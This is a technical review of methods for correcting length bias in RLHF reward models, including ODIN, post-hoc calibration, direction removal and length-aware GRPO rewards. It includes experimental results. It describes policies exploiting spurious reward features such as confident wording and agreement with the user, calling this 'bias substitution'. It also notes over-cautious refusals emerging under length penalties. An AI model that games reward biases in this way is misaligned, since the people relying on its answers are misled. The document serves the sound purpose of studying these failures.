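The paper sorts the pairs in the last two columns by whether the longer or the shorter answer won, although its labels, "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral", suggest two types of query. Any reward model that favors long answers will therefore make fewer errors in one column and more in the other, even if every query needs the same amount of detail.

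Both uniform corrections also lowered accuracy when Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other base models, so the loss of accuracy on this dataset is real. The adaptive method, which had raised accuracy in the first experiment, lowered it in these two. Accuracy fell from 64.5% for the uncorrected reward model to 63.3% with Llama-3-8B, and from 63.3% to 62.9% with Vicuna-13B. The adaptive method was still more accurate than the uniform corrections with both models.

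The loss of accuracy also depends on the dataset. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, ODIN's accuracy was only 0.3 points below the uncorrected model's. Some loss is expected, because the labels include any length bias the annotators had. By Singhal and colleagues' count, always picking the longer WebGPT answer would match the labels about 56% of the time, not far below ODIN's 57.9%.

PPO training lengthened the average response from 198 tokens to 261 with the uncorrected reward model, 228 with the adaptive one and 206 with ODIN. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's responses to the uncorrected policy's in 37% of comparisons and the reverse in 28%. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. These win rates are not adjusted for length, so GPT-4o's bias toward long answers may have helped the adaptive policy do better than ODIN's.

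### Fitting a curve to the bias

The correlation in ODIN's loss detects only a straight-line relation. In Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the correction, called FiMi-RM, first learns the shape of the relation. Training has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small network $f$ that sees only the length of a response, so that its output $f(\ell)$ correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
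3. Continue training the reward model with a penalty on that correlation, switching between the reward model and $f$ every eight steps.

In the last stage the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r) + |\rho(r, f(\ell))|$$

Because $f$ keeps adapting, it can fit any dependence on length that remains in the reward model. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

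A linear correction doesn't fit a curve like this. Suppose the bias adds one point by 100 tokens and no more after that. A penalty of 0.3 points per hundred tokens leaves a 100-token response 0.7 points too high and a 500-token response 0.5 points too low. The correction therefore puts the longer response at a 1.2-point disadvantage, although the original reward model gave both lengths the same bias.

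On Anthropic's data, FiMi-RM lowered a Qwen2.5-7B reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the preferred response was longer, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on the rest. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Gemma2-9B, overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. ODIN also preserved overall accuracy in these tests, which fits Bu and colleagues' finding that uniform corrections do little harm on this dataset.

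When the Qwen reward model chose the best of eight responses, correcting it raised the length-controlled win rate over the starting policy from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the chosen responses from an average of 148 tokens to 125. Direct preference optimization on pairs the reward model had labeled gave a similar improvement, from 58.6% to 62.2%. The resulting policy also followed slightly more instructions on IFEval, a benchmark that a program can score (19.0% against 17.4%). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal correlation between reward and length may not be zero, since people often want detailed responses and sometimes ask for them.

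### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction needs no training at all. It subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

A common choice for the length penalty is $\alpha = 0.001$ per character, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point. But reward models score on different scales. On RewardBench 2, one of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested scored good responses an average of 20.2 points above bad ones, while the difference for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 2.8 points. The same penalty would barely affect the Skywork model's choices but could reverse many of AllenAI-Llama-8B's.

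Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They treat the reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they collect the scores and lengths of many responses. For any given length, they take the responses closest to it in length, fit a straight line that gives the nearest ones the most weight, and read off the expected reward $\hat r(\ell)$. They repeat the fit a few times with less weight on outliers, then subtract:

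$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(\ell(y))$$

If 200-word responses score 1.5 on average and 400-word responses score 2.3, a 400-word response must now score more than 0.8 points higher than a 200-word one to rank above it. The method needs no labels, works with any reward model that returns a score, and processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. It also adjusts to the scale of the reward model's scores, which a fixed penalty can't do.

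The correction's main assumption, stated explicitly in the paper, is that expected true reward is the same at every length. If the 400-word responses really are half a point better on average, the correction also removes that half point.

The correction can also introduce a bias against length when it pools responses to different prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while those to another have 300 and 400 words and both score 5. The reward model has no length preference on either prompt. But a straight line fitted to the four points rises by 1.6 points per hundred words, and subtracting it puts the longer response to each prompt 1.6 points behind an equally good shorter one. Lamparth and colleagues later found that this can happen with real reward models.

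Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the method reduced the average size of the pooled rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023, while the linear penalty reduced it only to 0.209. Applying the penalty and then the regression raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points, though four models' scores fell by up to about one point.

Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization. This raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and 7 points for a Gemma one, compared with using uncorrected scores. Preference training had lowered the policies' average score on eight other benchmarks, including GSM8K, and both the regression and the linear penalty made that drop smaller. The regression can also correct for other features that a program can count. Correcting for the number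 of lists in a response raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points on average.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state $h$, written $w\cdot h$, plus a constant in some models. Fein and colleagues look for the part of $h$ that changes when a solution gets wordier. They average the states of verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems, subtract the average for concise correct solutions to the same problems, and scale the difference to length one:

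$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}\|}, \qquad h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

The second formula is a projection that removes the part of the state along $p$ and leaves the part at right angles to $p$ unchanged.

In an invented example, the state has only two numbers and the last layer's weights are $w = (1, -2)$. The average concise correct solution is at $(4, 1)$ and the average verbose one is at $(4.6, 1.8)$. The difference, $(0.6, 0.8)$, already has length one, so it is $p$.

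| Response | State before | Reward before | Part along $p$ | State after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise correct | (4, 1) | 2.0 | 3.2 | (2.08, −1.56) | 5.2 |
| Verbose correct | (4.6, 1.8) | 1.0 | 4.2 | (2.08, −1.56) | 5.2 |
| Wrong | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.9 | (1.36, −1.02) | 3.4 |

Before the edit, this reward model subtracts a point for wordiness, so the verbose correct solution scores lower than the wrong one. After the edit, the two correct solutions score the same, and both score higher than the wrong one. The general rise in scores doesn't matter, because only the differences between scores count.

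As a side effect, the edit widens the concise solution's lead over the wrong one from 0.5 points to 1.8, because the wrong solution extends less far along $p$. A wrong solution that extended further along $p$ than the correct ones would have gained more from the edit and could have overtaken them. The method therefore assumes that $p$ contains little besides wordiness.

Removing $p$ from the state gives the same scores as removing it from the last layer's weights, because

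$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

In the example, the new weights are $(1.6, -1.2)$, which again give the concise solution 5.2 points. With a last layer like this, a developer can edit the weights once and then run the reward model as usual.

The next table shows how the edit affected the five reward models on the GSM8K pairs, where accuracy should not depend on wordiness, and on RewardBench 2. Each cell gives the values before and after the edit.

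| Reward model | Concise correct against wrong | Verbose correct against wrong | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 26.4% → 24.2% | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 69.8% → 69.0% | 0.465 → 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 85.4% → 85.4% | 0.296 → 0.305 |
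| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 89.4% → 89.5% | 0.267 → 0.305 |

The GSM8K results are the best evidence for any of these methods, because the correct answer stays the same while the length changes. After the edit, AllenAI-Llama-8B recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to padding, and its accuracy on concise solutions did not fall. Skywork-Llama-8B improved much less, and its small gain was not statistically significant. DeBERTa dropped below 50% on both kinds of pair, which confirms that its apparent skill with verbose solutions was a preference for length.

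Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that the new accuracy is statistically "non-inferior" to the original, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss of 1.9 points could matter to a developer choosing between models.

The pooled correlation fell only for DeBERTa. It rose for the other four, though the rise was significant only for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A rise would be expected, because these models penalized wordiness and the edit removed some of the penalty.

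### Does the edit improve best-of-N selection?

Fein and colleagues then had each reward model choose among 64 responses per prompt, all from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For GSM8K, they fitted the correction on 512 questions and tested it on another 807. For AlpacaEval, they computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, and tested it on 512 other prompts. The correlations are within-prompt, and the win rate compares the edited reward model's chosen responses with the original's.

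| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
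| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8% → 65.7% |

Mean accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models averaged 69.4% before and after the edit. Their scores barely correlated with length on these ordinary solutions, so the edit had little to correct.

On AlpacaEval the edit helped four of the five reward models, three of them by less than two points over an even split. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, made significantly worse choices after the edit. The new direction is also harder to interpret than the GSM8K one, because nobody checked that the longest and shortest responses to a prompt were equally good. The difference between them therefore includes any useful content that the longer ones had.

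Removing a single direction doesn't always remove all the information about length. A linear classifier using AllenAI-Llama-8B's internal state could rank a verbose solution above a concise one 99.6% of the time. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction that classifier had used, a new classifier was right 50.9% of the time, about chance. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, accuracy fell only from 100% to 77.0%, so this smaller model must also represent length in other ways.

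### Editing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* intervenes earlier in the network. It records the activation of every neuron on 500 examples from RewardBench and finds the neurons that correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model later scores a response, the method sets each of these neurons to its median activation over the 500 examples. Those neurons then have the same values for every response, so differences in their activation can no longer affect which response scores higher.

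The paper's example is a question about why leaves change color. The reward model FsfairX scored a long, well-formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short correct one (−3.031 vs. −3.047). After the edit, the correct answer scored higher (−3.063 vs. −3.125).

The average effects are much smaller. On RewardBench pairs in which the shorter response is better, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, and that of a smaller reward model, GRM, from 89.3% to 89.4%. Accuracy also rose slightly when the longer response was better. The paper presents this as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy on the two kinds of pair, but an edit that has so little effect will also do little harm. The edit altered 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. When FsfairX labeled new training pairs, it preferred the longer response 63.2% of the time before the edit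 and 63.4% after.

Policies trained on the edited models' labels had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of policy and reward model, with gains of 0.4 to 4.4 points and almost no change in response length. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by up to one point in three combinations and fell slightly in the fourth. Since the edit targets five features at once and response length hardly changed, it isn't clear that reduced length bias explains these gains.

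### Choosing the edit for each dataset

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, selects which attributes to correct for each new dataset from a list of seven that includes length, confidence, formatting and sycophancy. The other editing methods apply the same correction to every dataset.

It first trains a small encoder on the differences between the internal states of preferred and rejected responses. Each attribute $a$ gets its own output $z_a$. For length, the encoder learns from natural differences in word count and from responses that a model has deliberately lengthened or shortened. The method then finds the direction $C_a$ in which the internal state varies along with $z_a$, and reduces the last layer's weight in that direction:

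$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\lambda = 1$, this is almost the same operation as Fein and colleagues' projection, but it finds the direction differently. BiasReducer picks the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount.

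For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies up to four of the edits that rank best overall. This step needs responses and scores but no labels. A sample of 200 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset 97% of the time.

Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. The largest gain was on Arena votes in which style and preference conflict, where average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, still only about chance. In RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the worse response is always the more elaborate one, so a reward model could improve on them simply by favoring short, plain text. The main results don't include the Easy pairs, which would show whether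 that happened.

Without labels, BiasReducer can't distinguish a harmful dependence from a justified one. If longer responses in a dataset really are better, a good reward model's scores will vary strongly with length, and the method may select the length edit for that reason. The limit on lost accuracy protects against this only on the original preference data.

GRPO training gave better evidence that the edit preserved quality. Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the responses 4.53 out of 10 with the edited reward model and 4.29 with the original. For a Llama policy, the edit shortened responses from 318 words to 291 and left the rating at about 4.0.

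### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what a developer has to supply and by the kinds of task on which the researchers tested them.

| Method | Preference labels | Retraining | What the developer must name | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pairs | To select the original pairs | Yes | Length | Both |
| ODIN | Yes | Yes | Length | Mostly open-ended |
| Adaptive heads | Yes | Yes | Length | Open-ended |
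| FiMi-RM | Yes | Yes | Length | Mostly open-ended |
| Linear penalty | No, except to tune $\alpha$ | No | Length | Both |
| Local regression | No | No | Any feature a program can measure | Both |
| Direction removal | No, but needs matched long and short responses | No | A bias with example pairs | Both |
| Neuron editing | 500 pairs, for tuning | No | Five features | Both |
| BiasReducer | For the original data, not for new datasets | Only a small encoder | A list of attributes | Both |

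A developer who can see only a reward model's scores can use only the linear penalty and the regression, because every other method needs the model's weights. None of the methods can find a bias that nobody has thought of, although BiasReducer can select which of its listed attributes to address.

The entries marked "Both" in the last column rest on evidence of very different strength. Most of the tests with checkable answers are benchmarks that include some mathematics or code, and a higher score on them doesn't show that length was the reason. Only the GSM8K pairs compare a short and a long solution with the same answer. On open-ended tasks, most of the studies use length-controlled win rates, which may discount useful content just as the corrections do.

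## Does removing length bias preserve correctness?

Correcting a reward model for length can make it better at recognizing correct GSM8K solutions, but a policy trained on the corrected scores may still become less accurate. If extra length no longer raises the score, confident wording or agreement with the user still might, so the policy may learn to rely on those instead. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where suppressing one bias makes the policy exploit another.

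### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell and whether any other spurious feature changed. A spurious feature is one that can affect the score without making the response better.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
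|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Suppose a correction shortens the average reply about winterizing a house from 400 words to 300. If the policy cut only repetition, the correction succeeded. If it cut the advice about the boiler, the result is overcorrection. If it cut caveats, stated guesses as facts and made more mistakes, the result is harmful substitution.

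The definition of harmful substitution counts a change in the other feature in either direction. A correction that made the policy less accurate and less flattering would therefore count, even though the policy would not have switched to flattery. The label is most informative when the other feature changes in the direction the reward model favors.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of mostly open-ended requests. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of λ points for every 100 tokens. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each.

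They then gave every policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the answer key. The last row of the table gives the chance that the policy stated a higher probability for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

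| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answer more confident than wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy got about 150 fewer trivia questions right than with no penalty, and it was slightly more confident. The gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04.

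The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52 at the stronger penalty, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty.

The drop in accuracy is also clear only at the stronger penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 brought them back to just below their starting length, and the drop in accuracy was within the noise. A penalty of 8 made them 11% shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues read the weaker penalty as a milder case of the same effect, but four seeds are too few to confirm this. Another reading is that undoing the growth in length does little harm, and that the damage comes from shortening responses further. The penalty of 8 was an overcorrection in the ordinary sense, although the shift in confidence puts it under harmful substitution in the table of outcomes.

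The loss was visible because TriviaQA has an answer key. Most of the training prompts have none, so a shorter, more confident reply to one of them could easily be mistaken for an improvement. MMLU also has an answer key, but a developer who had checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the penalty was harmless.

### Does lost hedging explain the result?

The proposed mechanism is that hedging makes an answer longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris" is about nine tokens longer than "The answer is Paris", so the stronger penalty lowers its score by roughly 0.7 points. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores even without a length penalty. When Fein and colleagues put this hedge in front of correct answers, their five reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a direct wrong answer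 higher than the same answer with a hedge.

This explanation has two versions. The penalty may remove hedges directly, because they add length. Or, once length no longer increases the reward, the reward model's bias toward confidence may have more influence on training, which is substitution in the strict sense. Confidence did not rise in the run without a penalty, which used the same reward model, so this bias was not enough by itself to raise it. Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the second version by checking whether reward rises with stated confidence among the trained policy's responses to one prompt, at equal length. They expect that it does but have not run the test.

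Either version explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. A policy that stops writing "I'm not sure" has not thereby forgotten who wrote a novel. Several other explanations for the lost accuracy are possible:

- **RLHF in general.** The runs without a penalty rule this out, since their accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting level.
- **General damage to the model.** The steady MMLU scores count against this. However, choosing a letter is easier than producing a name, so they don't exclude damage to free-form answering.
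- **Poorly scaled confidence.** Earlier research found that RLHF can distort a model's probabilities in a way that a simple rescaling repairs. Rescaling would not turn wrong answers into right ones, or restore the lost link between confidence and correctness.
- **Refusals or a changed answer format.** The penalized policy may have declined more questions, or answered in a form that the judge could not match to the key. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the judge compared answers with the key, but a refusal would fail that comparison too.

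The last explanation is worth checking directly, because refusals are short and so incur little length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who retested a similar penalty in PPO on three other language models and identified over-cautious refusals as the remaining fault. Their evidence was qualitative, and they did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalized policy. Counting the refusals and malformed answers on TriviaQA, then scoring the remaining answers separately, would show how much knowledge the policy had actually lost.

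A length penalty might also encourage agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post, apparently because agreeing takes fewer words than explaining an objection. But when the researchers used the models' separate one-word verdicts instead, they found no reliable link with length.

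The GRPO runs showed no clear shift towards agreeing with the user either. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the weaker penalty and 60% with the stronger penalty. The starting model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

### Retesting two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing methods, using five reward models to choose among 64 responses per prompt. One method, the calibration by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the score expected for a response's length. On AlpacaEval, it nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length that it targets, reducing the average size from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table shows the calibration's effect within prompts, where the selection takes place. The win rate compares the responses chosen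 after calibration with those chosen before.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval within-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | GSM8K within-prompt correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
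| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, all four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation. The correlation had started positive for three of them and was already negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B. On GSM8K, all five models ended with a positive correlation, and the four newer ones depended on length more than before.

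Pooling can explain both results. In AlpacaEval, answers to prompts that call for long answers may also get higher scores, which makes the correction too strong within each prompt. In school mathematics, harder problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes down and subtracting it gives longer solutions a bonus. Since shorter attempts at a problem tend to be correct more often, that bonus can favor wrong answers. This may be why AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, although Skywork-Llama-8B had a similar bonus and lost no accuracy.

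The losses on AlpacaEval are small, at most 1.8 points below an even split, and two reward models chose slightly better responses after calibration. Lamparth and colleagues used the same default calibration strength for every reward model, so a weaker setting might have done less harm. Huang and colleagues reported a smaller average loss across eight benchmarks, which is compatible with these results because an average can hide a loss on one benchmark.

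The other method, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state. It improved results on AlpacaEval for every model except AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had a win rate of 46.2%. Calibration gave that model a higher win rate, 48.7%, even though it left a within-prompt correlation of −0.099, compared with −0.011 after direction removal. A within-prompt correlation near zero therefore does not guarantee better choices. Neither test measured confidence or other features, so these losses could be due to overcorrection or substitution.

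The retest of direction removal is not an independent replication. Its figures match those that Fein and colleagues published, and Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer co-wrote both studies. The comparison with calibration also comes from researchers who developed the competing method.

### Why a fixed set of responses can't settle the question

Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of responses, as RewardBench does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish between four outcomes: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set, because the outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from.

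The proof constructs four cases that look identical to any such test but end differently. Suppose a response has a length $\ell$, a confidence $c$ and a true quality $q$, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The original reward is $\ell + c + q$, and the correction removes the first term:

$$r = \ell + c + q, \qquad r' = c + q$$

Let the starting policy's features follow a normal distribution in which confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Length has a correlation of $\rho_{\ell c}$ with confidence and $\rho_{\ell q}$ with quality. With a reward like this, the ideal RLHF policy moves the mean of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Under the original reward, mean confidence therefore moves by $(\rho_{\ell c}+1)/\beta$, and under the corrected reward by $1/\beta$. The same calculation works for quality, so the correction changes the two means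 by

$$\Delta c = -\frac{\rho_{\ell c}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta q = -\frac{\rho_{\ell q}}{\beta}$$

The table sets $\beta$ to 1 and varies only the starting policy.

| $\rho_{\ell c}$ | $\rho_{\ell q}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
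| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer responses are slightly better and less confident. The original reward for length was therefore raising quality and holding confidence down, and removing it reverses both effects. In the first row, the longer responses are worse, so removing the same reward helps. The reward model, the correction and the test responses are the same in every row, so every benchmark score is the same too. (The published proof uses positive correlations between length and confidence, which make confidence fall in the middle two rows, but the argument is otherwise the same.)

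The proof works only if the test responses don't come from the starting policy. When they come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, a tester can weight each response in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$ and estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample contains too few of them.

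The result also shows only that benchmarks can fail, not how often they do, so they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. These correlations make RewardBench accuracy a useful predictor, but they are far enough below 1 that a correction could score well and still do harm.

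### What would be enough

Measuring the trained policies does distinguish the outcomes. A developer who knows how much true quality and each spurious feature changed between the two policies can read the outcome from the table of definitions. The proof is therefore short, but the measurements are hard to obtain.

We can measure the true quality of trivia answers with an answer key, but people or a model must judge advice and explanations, and both have their own length biases. The theorem therefore shows where to measure a correction's effects, but not how to measure correctness without a verifier.

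The method also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, though a very short response has no room for ten exclamation marks. It compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones. It sorts features into spurious and relevant ones, although length is often both. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and count a partly useful feature as relevant, so their method can overlook some substitution.

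### What published studies have measured

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting reward or preference biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction worked without causing other harm. Five, including the two retested methods, saw quality fall in at least one setting. Twelve reported better responses after training or selection but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect or a hidden loss. These include ODIN, FiMi-RM and the rewritten pairs of Kim and colleagues. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

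The missing evidence does not show failure, and the twelve favorable results still carry some weight. One of those studies did track refusals of harmless requests, which rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The verdicts also depend on criteria that Lamparth and colleagues introduced after most of this research had appeared.

One response to substitution is to correct several biases at once. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 69.3%, the same as after removing length alone. But RewardBench 2 scores fixed responses, so this result can't show what a policy trained with the corrected reward model would exploit, which could still be a feature that nobody had listed.

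Lamparth and colleagues recommend these tests for any new correction:

1. Use the corrected reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report changes in correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user.
2. Start from at least two policies from different model families.
3. Fit the correction on more than one kind of data, such as human and model labels, and check whether the outcome changes.
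4. Report how widely the rewards are spread before and after. Halving every score leaves all rankings intact but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$.
5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward model, the correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something useful.

The GRPO experiment itself does not meet this standard. It used one starting policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and only two penalties above zero.

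## How can length be controlled during training, with and without a verifier?

A developer can adjust for length when the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, instead of correcting the reward model. The linear penalty that lowered TriviaQA accuracy was a crude way to do this, because it penalized every response for its length, however good it was. More careful methods favor a short response only over longer ones that are no better. This is fairly easy with a verifier, because all correct responses to a problem earn the same reward. Preferring the shortest of them doesn't reduce correctness, provided that no wrong response can gain enough from being short to score higher than a correct one.

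### Rewarding brevity among correct answers

Arora and Zanette proposed a widely used penalty of this kind in 2025. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,\Big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\Big(\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}\Big)\Big)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.89, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and a wrong response of any length earns 0.

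Correct responses therefore always score higher than wrong ones, but a long correct response can still have a negative advantage. Li and colleagues, whose GRPO runs doubled the length of Qwen3's responses, show that this is unavoidable when nearly every response in a group is correct. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are correct and score 0.8 on average, while the wrong one scores 0. The group mean is then 0.75, so a long correct response that scores 0.71 has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely. This does little harm if the model can already solve the problem in fewer words.

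Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, go further and make the penalty depend on how often the model succeeds. Their method, DDCA, calculates one advantage for correctness and another for length, then subtracts the second from the first with a fixed weight. For a correct response $i$, the length advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{len}} = \frac{n}{N}\Big(\sigma(z_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(z_j)\Big)$$

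where $n$ of the $N$ responses are correct, $z_i$ is the response's length in standard deviations from the correct average, and the sum covers the other correct responses. Wrong responses get a length advantage of zero. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, length counts a quarter as much as when it succeeds every time. The pressure to be brief therefore grows as the model masters a problem.

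They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The last column averages results on GSM8K, the 2025 AIME and two other mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 85.1% (1,921) | 25.0% (11,202) | 68.1% (6,061) |
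| Linear penalty on correct responses | 76.1% (421) | 23.3% (10,160) | 64.6% (4,747) |
| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 26.5% (9,616) | 68.5% (4,908) |

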